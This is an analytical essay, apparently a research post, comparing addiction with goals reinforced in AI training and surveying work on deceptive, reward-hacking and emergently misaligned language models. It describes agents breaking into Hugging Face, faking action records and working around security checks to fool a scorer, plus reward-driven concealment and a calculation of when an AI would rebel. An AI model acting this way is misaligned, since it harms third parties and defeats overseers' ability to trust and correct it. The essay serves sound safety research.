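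The essay's explanation of lying is more useful. Dave needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who want him to stop using drugs. They would refuse if they believed he meant to carry on, so he has a reason to convince them he will stop. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say psychiatrists treat it almost as an axiom that "addicts lie", but add in a note that patients seem to lie only when they can gain from it. This fits the evidence that people often tell the truth about drug use when doing so is safe. Patients can gain a lot by lying on a psychiatric ward, where doctors control the medicines.

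They acknowledge limits to the comparison. Addiction tends to damage people's thinking, which limits the harm they can do, and AI has no such limit by default. We also find people with addictions easy to understand because they are human, whereas an AI system might badly misunderstand us without intending to deceive. They also don't claim that patients match the case that most worries many AI researchers, in which a model behaves well only until its developers can no longer change it. When they wrote, they knew of one reported example of a computer model that had learned the wrong goal in the relevant way, so their argument rested mainly on theory and evidence from patients.

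### The argument in five steps

The comparison depends on an argument that can be stated without mentioning addiction:

1. An AI system has a narrow goal, such as passing one kind of test.
2. Its planning skills can serve any goal it has.
3. The people overseeing it would block this goal if they knew about it.
4. Deceiving them would help the system reach the goal.
5. The system can work this out.

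If all five are true, the system has a reason to deceive its overseers about that goal, but not about anything else.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive anyone. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this question by defining deception by its effects. A system deceives someone when its output gives that person a false belief, the person acts reasonably on the belief, and the action serves the system's objective. This definition makes deception easier to study, but a system can meet it without planning. A moth with spots like an owl's eyes would roughly meet it when a bird mistakes the moth for an owl and leaves it alone. Evidence of deception in this sense can't show that a goal has recruited planning, so we also need to know how the system came to deceive.

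Language models probably differ in whether they have standing goals. A model without one might still alter a software test whenever its program fails, just because that response was rewarded in training, much as a cue triggers a habit. Developers can check for this by making the test impossible to alter. A model with only the habit will keep trying to alter the test or give up, while a model that aims to pass will look for another way to do so.

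The claim about planning skills is also open to doubt, because a model that plans software projects well might be poor at working out what someone has noticed. But language models learn from text that includes many examples of deception, such as spy novels, court reports and advice on surprise parties. Chen and colleagues divide the ability to deceive into three parts: perceiving the situation, planning, and carrying out the plan. A system can be good at one and bad at another. Sam, the methamphetamine user, for example, could plan to look sober but couldn't carry out the plan.

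Overseers wouldn't block every narrow goal. A model that aims to write short programs can do so openly if its developers like short programs, just as Tetiana in Ukraine has little to hide from a boyfriend who knows about her drug use. Overseers are much more likely to block reward hacking, which developers will usually try to train away.

Deception can also work against an agent's goal. Suppose an agent that works honestly passes one test in ten. If it cheats and hides the cheating, it passes 60% of the time, but the other 40% of the time its developers catch it and it never passes another test. If only today's test counts, the agent should cheat. If it could otherwise expect to pass two more tests later, it should stay honest, because cheating gives it an average of 1.8 passes in total and honesty gives it 2.1. Honesty becomes the better choice above 1.25 expected future passes. Planning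 further ahead can therefore make a system more honest as well as better at deceiving. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner note that a completely short-sighted agent couldn't plan a deception, but the prospect of later punishment wouldn't deter such an agent either.

The last step requires only that the system believe its overseers would interfere and that deception would help. It could be wrong about both, just as a gambler might carefully hide a bank statement that his wife would never have opened.

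A system that meets all five conditions might still tell the truth if it has also learned an aversion to lying that outweighs the goal. Dave presumably cares about his family, but he still steals from them. We need evidence about actual models to know whether training for honesty would restrain an AI system any better than caring about his family restrains Dave.

### A model that researchers trained to hide its objective

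*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. It also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tested the model's behaviour, examined its inner workings and analysed its training data.

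As an invented example of a flaw, suppose the reward model gave extra points to any answer that contained a proverb. The trained model would slip proverbs into its answers, but would answer no if an auditor asked whether it had a special reason to use them.

Several of the teams identified the objective, but their success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. Similarly, a husband who has the bank statements is in a much better position than one who can only ask questions.

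The audit is good evidence that a model can hide a narrow objective from people looking for one, but weak evidence that a narrow goal leads a model to deceive, because the researchers trained the concealment directly. The model never had to work out that anyone would disapprove of its objective, or plan how to keep it secret.

*AuditBench* (2026) continues this work by evaluating auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Models specially trained for such tests may be unusually easy to catch. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. An objective that a model picked up gradually during long, varied training might leave fainter traces.

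### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Much clearer evidence of planning comes from agents at OpenAI that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can run commands and keep working on a task by itself. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). When the investigators say that agents "wanted" or "believed" something, they mostly rely on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

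OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. By mistake, perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

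According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task. They could have submitted the codes it gave them and received full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check the records of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one, which shows that a false belief about overseers is enough to start a deception.

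Some of them tried to replace their target with an easier one. Others worked on altering the records or on finding out how the scorer operated. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, and about 700 agents joined it. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
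|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computing resources or logins | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

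The agents planned flexibly, as the argument predicts. They held back a cheat that they expected to fail and looked for ways to make it work. Breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal that served another, learning about the scorer, which they pursued in order to pass. Many also collected logins and computing resources, which fits Bostrom's list at least as well as Dave's thefts do.

Their behaviour fits the list less well on self-preservation. Some agents ended their own runs, or seriously risked ruining their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One with a large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Their goal was evidently broader than passing their own test, whereas a gambler would rarely stake his last £100 to show strangers how a machine works. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by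 helping. One researcher also noted that training had sometimes encouraged the agents to collaborate.

The incident involved concealment as well as planning. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% succeeded in faking some entries, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. When agents reasoned about manipulating their records, they always aimed to fool the automatic scorer. They also worked around automatic security checks, but very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which spelled out what they were doing.

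This pattern suggests that the agents hid things mainly from whatever they expected to stop them. It also counts against Chen and colleagues' claim that capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so once circumstances trigger it, because the agents could have tried to deceive many more people than they did. Perhaps they had little reason to, since they expected a program to judge their work and saw no sign of a person watching.

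Moral objections made little difference. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

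METR understood that the research model behind about 95% of the agents had not been specially built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The incident is therefore better evidence than the audit that a goal alone can lead a model to plan and conceal. But the agents had been told to hack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking for the test, so we can't infer that a model would break into another company to complete an ordinary task such as bookkeeping.

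The investigation also had serious limits. It didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know whether earlier rewards for cheating had produced it. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### When narrow training makes a model worse at everything

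If a narrow goal recruits deception, the model should stay honest wherever a lie wouldn't serve the goal. Jan Betley and colleagues found a different pattern, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model trained this way praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, all in conversations unrelated to code.

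Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither set of models showed the same effect. Insecure code for a security class is still insecure, but providing it doesn't betray the user. So the models trained on insecure code without a teaching request had probably learned something about what sort of assistant they were, as well as how to write bad code.

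The accountant's lies protect her betting, but a model trained on insecure code doesn't get to write more of it by giving a false answer about history. The model's dishonesty seems to have come with a general change for the worse, so no goal was needed to produce it. These models are more like people who were dishonest before they ever gambled.

Later tests show how much the spread varies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight publicly available models on 13 sets of bad examples. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any question on the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

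shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before training and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17 / 0.40, or 0.425. The average shift across all behaviours and training sets ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible. Control models that had learned good answers to the same training questions hardly changed.

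Deception rose most consistently. It increased in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 training sets. For Gemma-4-31B, deception shifted by 0.425, although the model's overall shift was only 0.079. This may partly reflect the measure, because deceptive answers were already common before training (46–70%), which leaves less room for an increase and makes any increase look larger. A model that has become less capable may also give false answers by mistake, but Gemma-4-31B's scores on capability tests barely changed.

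Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used AI models as judges. They also suspect that the model with almost no shift may have changed so little because their training method could adjust only part of its unusual architecture. Its result is therefore weak evidence that newer models are immune.

Learning to reward hack on one kind of test can also make a model behave worse in ways unrelated to tests. This matters more for the comparison with addiction, because reward hacking is the closest thing in AI to a narrow drive. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to reward hack in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for their products. After further training to behave well in conversation, the model still misbehaved in some contexts. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment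 by training models to reward hack on harmless tasks.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Surprisingly, training a model on code can change what it says about Nazis. The training examples include no cases of the assistant behaving well outside code, so they don't correct a model that becomes malicious in general. To behave badly only in code, the model would also have to learn to limit the bad behaviour to code, which the examples don't train it to do.

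Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* makes a more technical version of this argument. Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the training examples. The research found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. It argues that this broad solution achieves a lower loss than a narrow one, is more stable, and has more influence on the kind of text the model first learned from. Perhaps this is because ordinary writing contains many people who behave badly in general and few who do so only in one area, such as writing software.

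*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found another sign of a shared solution. It ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by their connection to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. This supports a common mechanism but doesn't prove one, because heads in the same position may not do exactly the same job.

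*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that the spread of bad behaviour might be easier to explain by looking at the model before fine-tuning. It examines how similarly the original model already represents the bad examples and other topics. If that similarity predicts where bad behaviour will appear, developers could estimate the risk before training on a set of examples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. It also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the examples. A handful of good examples at first seemed enough to cure the model, but this quick cure depended largely on the length of the answers. When the answers were made similar in length, models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training changed. This weakens the idea that narrow training permanently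 gives a model a bad character, though an unstable effect could still do damage.

### What confines it

If the broad lesson is easy to learn because no training example shows where it stops applying, adding good examples should help. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish.

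The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the researchers asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to limit its misaligned answers to questions about the sea, rather than to questions about recipes.

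They found the same with insecure code mixed into ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the instructions asked it to format its answer like a piece of code, the rate was 25%. With that instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure. A model trained on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code could also still misbehave when given such cues.

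When a specific cue triggers this kind of misalignment, the models misbehave in many different ways that serve no common purpose, whereas the accountant's dishonesty serves a narrow one. Their behaviour is more like a habit set off by a cue than like planning for a goal, although a habit usually produces the same response each time.

The effect of training a model on bad behaviour also depends on what the behaviour appears to mean. In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the training examples that the behaviour is acceptable, such as that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. The model still learns the behaviour, but seems less likely to take on the character of an assistant that betrays people. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that instructions similar to the added statement could trigger it, even if they had the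 opposite meaning. They also found that the models trained on code for teaching, which had seemed safe in the original study, could misbehave when a question mentioned an educational purpose. Training on examples that the model had written itself generally reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Whether bad behaviour spreads therefore seems to depend on what else the model learns alongside it and on what the behaviour implies about the assistant. It also depends a lot on the model, for reasons that remain unclear. These findings don't show whether bad behaviour that doesn't spread serves a goal. The Hugging Face agents mostly hid things from the scorer, which suggests that their deception served one, but METR didn't investigate how they would have behaved in other circumstances.

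Researchers could distinguish between the possibilities by training a model to cheat on one kind of test and then asking it four kinds of question. Truthful answers to half of the questions would lead someone to stop the cheating, while answers to the other half would have no consequences. Within each half, some questions would resemble the training examples and an equal number would look like ordinary conversation.

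| Question | If a goal recruits the lying | If a cue sets it off | If it has spread generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth would stop the cheating; resembles training | Lies | Lies | Lies |
| Truth would stop the cheating; looks ordinary | Lies | Tells the truth | Lies |
| Nothing depends on it; resembles training | Tells the truth | Lies | Lies |
| Nothing depends on it; looks ordinary | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Lies |

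Real models would probably show a mixture, so researchers would have to compare how often the models lied in each case. But a test that uses only ordinary questions with nothing at stake can detect only the general spread.

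## How a compulsion differs from a goal that training reinforced

A model that lied only when the truth would stop its cheating would behave much like the accountant who hides her betting. Its motives could still be very different from hers. Reinforcement alone doesn't distinguish the model's goal from her compulsion, because it shaped her betting too. Winning made her more likely to bet again, just as cocaine makes a rat more likely to press a lever.

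A motive can be both reinforced and compulsive, because reinforcement concerns where it came from and compulsion concerns how hard it is to resist. To find a real difference between the accountant and the model, we need to look at what the reward strengthens and what else changes as each of them learns.

Addiction also changes a person in many other ways. A drug acts directly on the brain, which is why Redish added an extra term for it in his model of runaway value. Many people also go through withdrawal and lose sleep, money and friends, all of which can give them new reasons to use the drug. In a model, training changes only the parameters, and developers usually don't change those after release. Each bet the accountant places can strengthen her betting, but a released model could cheat a thousand times without becoming more likely to cheat, unless its developers used those attempts for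 further training.

### What a single reward strengthens

Many developers train language models with policy gradient methods. The basic rule is simple. After each attempt, the algorithm compares the score with the usual score. If the attempt did better than usual, the algorithm makes every step in it more likely, and if it did worse, less likely. In symbols:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × the sum, over all steps, of ∇ log π(step | situation)

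θ stands for the model's parameters, R is the score, b is the usual score, and α sets the size of the change. π is the probability the model gives a step in a particular situation, and moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that step more likely. (R − b) is the same for every step in the attempt, so a step that contributed nothing to the score gets the same credit as one that produced it.

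Suppose a model has to repair a program, and a scorer gives it 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails. The average score, b, is 0.2. In one attempt, the model plans to alter the test, alters it, deletes the record of the change and tells the user that it repaired the program. The program passes the altered test, so the score, R, is 1, and R − b is 0.8.

We can simplify the arithmetic by treating each step as a yes-or-no choice with its own parameter, the logarithm of its odds. If α is 1, far larger than in practice, the rule raises each parameter by 0.8 × (1 − the step's probability).

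| Step | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to alter the test | 10% | 19% |
| Alters the test | 50% | 60% |
| Deletes the record | 20% | 32% |
| Tells the user it repaired the program | 40% | 52% |

The chance of the whole sequence rises from 0.4% to about 1.9%. One reward has made the plan, the concealment and the cover story more likely along with the act, even though the scorer checked only the test.

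Over many attempts, though, the credit for irrelevant steps tends to cancel out. Suppose the model cheats in 100 attempts, then lies about it in 40 and confesses in the other 60. All 100 attempts score 1. Each lie raises the parameter for lying by 0.48, and each confession lowers it by 0.32. The increases and decreases both total 19.2, so the model becomes no more likely to lie.

If the scorer also reads the reports and gives 0 to any model that confesses, each confession scores 0.2 lower than usual and so raises the parameter for lying by 0.08. The increases then total 24, and there are no decreases. A scorer that penalizes confessions but can't detect cheating will therefore train the model to lie.

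A gambler's partner can also reward lying without meaning to. He tells her that his overtime has been cut, and she sympathises and stops asking. If the truth would have started a row, she is rewarding the lie and punishing confession. But his reward comes within seconds of the lie, whereas the model gets a single score for its false report and everything else it did. Lying may therefore be easier for him to learn, because he can tell what brought the relief.

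In both cases, the lie has to occur before a reward can strengthen it. When the man's first cover story succeeds, he may become more likely to invent something whenever his partner asks, not just to mention overtime again. A model's parameters also affect its behavior in many situations, so rewarding one false report can make others more likely. The reinforcement rule doesn't determine how far this spreads.

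### Whether reward becomes the thing wanted

According to an influential argument in AI safety, an agent trained with reward doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so the resulting disposition can be aimed at something other than reward. If a model altered a test because the test was failing, and was rewarded, then training strengthens its tendency to alter failing tests, even if the model has no idea that a score exists.

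The argument fits addiction quite well. Most gamblers want to bet, not to get dopamine, which many have never heard of. Pickard's hospital patients, who were dependent on opioids but thought they had flu, didn't crave the drug that would have relieved them. People can also avoid heroin because they know it would feel wonderful. They care about their families and don't want to become someone who cares mainly about heroin.

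Training selects for high reward, but that doesn't mean reward must become the goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanied it in training, such as passing tests or pleasing users.

A better reply is that language models have already been trained on text about scorers and how developers use them before reinforcement learning starts, so a model may well reason early in training about what a scorer will check. If that reasoning leads to a higher score, the policy gradient rule strengthens it along with everything else the model produced in that attempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days reasoning about their scorer, which shows that models can reason this way, though satisfying the scorer may have been only a means to passing.

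Agents that plan by predicting reward also have a more direct way of coming to want reward, since they choose actions by how much reward they predict. People plan partly in this way, and some pursue pleasure for its own sake.

The argument therefore shows only that reward doesn't have to become the goal. Researchers could test a particular model by offering it a choice between repairing the program for a score of 0 and leaving it broken for a score of 1. A model that wants working programs should choose the repair, provided it believes the description of the scores.

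### Writing 48 when the answer is 24

The closest thing to a compulsion that developers have reported in a language model is a failure in mathematics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls it "answer thrashing", in which the model reasons its way to one answer but keeps writing another. In the published example, the model correctly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but repeatedly wrote 48. It noticed the mistake each time, wrote "I keep writing 48", and at one point suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it derived 24 and then gave the answer as 48.

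The cause was a wrong answer key in training, which had given the model more reward for writing 48. Anthropic traced the mistake through the model's internal activity to a feature (a pattern researchers can link to a particular concept or output) for saying 48. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Apparently, the model had memorised the wrong answer but could still calculate the right one.

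Results from a later model showed that wrong answer keys weren't the only cause of thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports thrashing over things like variable names in code, and suggests that memorised sequences in general can produce it. It estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to occur at any appreciable rate outside training.

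Anthropic also measured internal activity associated with emotions. Averaged over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, activity linked to words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" jumped when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity linked to "calm" and "content" moved in the opposite direction. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in some of these episodes. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but many of those showed no distress, so the figure doesn't measure how often thrashing occurred.

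These measurements show that the model represents something like distress at the right moments, but they can't show that it feels any. Even without feeling anything, a model that has learned from human writing would need some representation of frustration to write "AAGGH" in the right place.

Thrashing resembles compulsion in some ways. The model writes that it will answer 24 and then answers 48, much as a gambler says she will stop and then places another bet. Earlier reward produced the behaviour, and something in the problem triggers it. In an interview with Anthropic, one instance of Opus 4.6 described this as a conflict between what it computes and "what you're compelled to do". That description is weak evidence, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about compulsion and Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed.

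Habit seems a better description than compulsion. In January, people often write last year's date even though they know what year it is and don't want it to be last year. Similarly, nothing suggests that the model wants the answer to be 48, or would do anything to bring that about. A compulsion is a kind of motivation, and this looks more like a well-learned response that comes out before the correct one. In most cases the model recovers, so the response isn't irresistible either.

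Thrashing also involves neither planning nor concealment. The model repeatedly writes in its reasoning that it has made a mistake, where anyone reading can see it. The Hugging Face agents planned and concealed a great deal but seldom showed any sign of struggling against what they were doing. A man with an addiction may hide vodka from his wife and hate himself for drinking it, but so far researchers have observed concealment and signs of struggle mostly in separate models.

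### Models at the slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied behavior that looks more like addiction itself. Six language models, all small or old by 2026 standards, played a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so the models lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. They could stop at any time, and the best choice was to stop immediately.

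The models went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games when every bet was fixed at $10. When they chose their own bets, they went bankrupt in about 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

The size of this difference is misleading. A model that bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average, so with fixed bets they could hardly go bankrupt however poor their bets were.

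Lee and colleagues ran better comparisons. In one, the fixed bet equalled the largest bet a model could choose in the other games. Averaged over three models, bankruptcy was still more common at every bet size when models could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points. In another, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 stake, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss, perhaps partly because it could no longer afford to bet $70. In a similar comparison, it placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games. So being able to change the bet made the model more reckless, and also made it start more games and play for longer.

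Lee and colleagues also looked for chasing by measuring how much the bet rose, as a share of the remaining money, after a loss. It rose by 58% on average when the model chose its own bets, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. Some of this rise is automatic, because after a model with $100 loses a $10 bet, the same bet is 11% of its remaining money instead of 10%. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so a model that alternated between betting 10% and 20% of its money would show an average rise of 50%, since each doubling counts as 100%. However, there is other evidence of chasing in five of the six models, where references to recovering losses were more common in the reasoning when the model could choose its bets.

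In a separate investment game, bankruptcies rose from about 19% to 36% when the prompt encouraged a model to set its own target, although one model's rate hardly changed. Many models raised their target during play, like a gambler who plans to stop once she is £100 up and then decides on £200. Models raised a stated target in 25–37% of games with this prompt and in almost none without it. But without the prompt, models had no reason to state a target that they could later raise.

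Lee and colleagues say they don't claim the models feel craving or withdrawal. Several other parts of addiction are missing too. Each game started afresh, so no model had tried to quit and failed, or lost anything outside the game. The models' parameters didn't change as they played, so winning couldn't have reinforced their betting. The models also had no one to hide their betting from.

The models may have been imitating gamblers described in their training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little, because adding an example of a player who kept raising his bets to the prompt increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. Their test rules out simple copying from the prompt, but not imitation of gamblers in the training text. An instruction to maximise expected value reduced the difference between fixed and variable betting in every model they tried it on,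 which suggests that misunderstanding the task was part of the problem. By contrast, few people with gambling disorder would improve much after a one-line reminder about the odds.

The study also experimented on two models whose parameters are public. Adding a pattern of internal activity taken from bold betting made both models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet less. Adding a different pattern, which helped to predict bold betting, had no effect. Researchers may therefore be able to detect a tendency in a model without having found what produces it.

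The study is good evidence that some language models make bad decisions when they can choose their own bets and targets, but it does little to show that they are compulsive. In a better test, researchers would have the model set a limit before playing, then offer it a way to make the limit binding. A model that regularly broke its own limits but made them binding when it could would resemble the gambler who gives her husband her bank card.

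### Where the two differ

How closely a reinforced goal resembles an addiction depends on several properties that can vary separately. In the table, "unknown" means nobody seems to have good evidence about AI models.

| | Addiction | Goal that training reinforced in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the agent's other aims | Common, though some people are content | Some signs in written reasoning; unknown whether they reflect lasting aims |
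| Cues and craving | Cues often set off cravings | Cues can set off behaviour; craving unknown |
| Satiation | Usually temporary | Unknown; probably depends on the goal |
| General ability | Often falls with heavy drug use | Need not fall, and may rise |
| Response to penalties | Many people cut down if a penalty is likely and soon | Training penalties change behaviour, but can teach concealment |
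| Wish to be rid of it | Common | Unknown |

The difference in the first row may be the most important. Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates the desire that moves him, and this conflict is much of why "compulsion" seems the right word. Reinforcement learning may remove such conflicts in a model. Suppose the model repairing a program writes "the user wouldn't want me to alter the test", stops, and scores 0. Because that is 0.2 below the usual score, training makes both the objection and the stopping less likely. After enough training, the model might cheat without hesitation.

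A gambler's objections to betting are harder to train away than a model's objections to a reinforced goal, because his rent is still due and his daughter is still upset however much he enjoys betting. But developers also train models to be honest, often on different tasks, so training may push a model both toward honesty and away from it. Answer thrashing shows that training can leave a conflict unresolved.

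Cues matter to both compulsions and trained goals. Dubiński and colleagues found that a request to format an answer like code can bring out bad behaviour that ordinary questions don't. It is much less clear that models have anything like a craving. Perhaps the nearest candidate is activity linked to the word "desperate", which Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview while the model was using a tool that returned no output. The model tried 847 times, and the activity built up gradually before it began to fluctuate. In some other cases, activity of this kind rose before the model reward hacked. Anthropic suggests that negative emotions, or representations of them, may contribute to such behaviour. But hard tasks could cause both the activity and the cheating. A craving is also by definition felt, and the activity doesn't show that the model feels anything.

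Whether a model's goal can be satisfied probably depends on exactly what training reinforced. A goal of passing today's test is complete when the test is over, but a goal of getting the highest possible total over all future tests is never complete. People with addictions fall in between, since a drinker may have had enough by midnight and want more the next evening. The urge to gamble may be harder to satisfy than the urge to drink, because a gambler can always bet her winnings.

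The analogy with addiction may be too reassuring about general ability. Unlike heavy drug use, reinforcement learning generally makes a model better at its tasks, so the training that gives it a bad goal can also make it better at pursuing that goal. However, a model that passes every test by altering the test learns little about repairing programs. In a footnote, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner float the idea of an artificial brake, which would give an AI system less computing power as its accumulated reward rises. This would also slow down a system that had earned its reward honestly, and it would give a cheating system a reason to hide how well it was doing.

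Penalties can change behaviour with or without being expected. An anaesthetist under random drug testing stops using drugs because she expects to lose her job if she is caught. A penalty in training can change a model without the model expecting anything, since a low score directly makes the steps before it less likely. But this affects only the cheating that developers catch. If they catch clumsy cheating and miss the careful kind, they will train the model to cheat carefully. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes this as a ratchet, in which each round of punishment leaves the same motive in place and makes it harder to detect. Families may do the same to a gambler. If her husband finds a bank statement, she may learn to switch to paperless ones.

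The last row matters most for treatment. According to Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, almost nobody stays sober without wanting to. A model has no obvious reason to want to lose a goal, because losing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. One small hint that a model might want to lose a trained tendency comes from Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings Anthropic published. Eleos interviewed Mythos Preview and found that it consistently said it would like to hedge less. But Eleos also found that the model's statements about itself closely followed the document Anthropic had written to describe its character, so we can't tell whether this was a wish or a learned answer. Developers would learn more from the pill test for Frankfurt's addicts, which they could adapt by offering a model further training that would remove the tendency, making clear that its choice would count,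 and seeing what it chose.

### Methadone and cheap rewards

Doctors sometimes treat severe opioid addiction by giving patients methadone or buprenorphine in place of heroin, rather than trying to remove their desire for opioids. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner explain that these drugs are also opioids, but patients take them by mouth, get less euphoria from them, and get less effect from any heroin they take afterwards. The treatment aims to reduce harm, including crimes people commit to pay for illegal drugs. It should also reduce some of the lying, since a patient with a prescription no longer has to hide spending rent money on heroin.

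Redwood Research's 2026 proposal applies a similar idea to AI. Some unintended preferences, such as a desire for high scores, might be very easy to satisfy. Developers who refuse to satisfy them give the model a reason to cheat. Redwood Research compares such preferences to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

The proposal has three main steps:

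1. Developers offer the model a choice on a realistic task. It can have a guaranteed payment, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most.
2. They adjust the payment until the model is about equally happy with either option.
3. While the model is in use, they give it that payment as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. They can add a small bonus for good work.

The reward could be a score of 1. To make it real, developers could update a copy of the model with that score and then never use the copy. They couldn't give every attempt in ordinary training a score of 1, because the usual score (b) would soon be 1 too, R − b would be zero, and the model would learn nothing.

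If all the model's preferences were easy to satisfy, it would have little reason to rebel unless it was very confident of success. Suppose that what the developers promise is worth 99% as much to the model as what it could get by taking control, and that it thinks there is a 90% chance they will keep their promise. Rebelling then makes sense only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance they will keep their promise, the threshold falls to about 50%. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether models have good reason to trust their developers.

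Offering a model a substitute depends on knowing what the model wants, which is where the comparison with methadone begins to fail. Doctors know which drug the patient takes and have a substitute that acts on the same receptors. Redwood Research tried its procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering small donations to charity among other things. The model denied having hidden preferences of this kind, though it chose a donation in one of the trials. Its denial may have been accurate, or it may have learned that admitting to such preferences is unwelcome.

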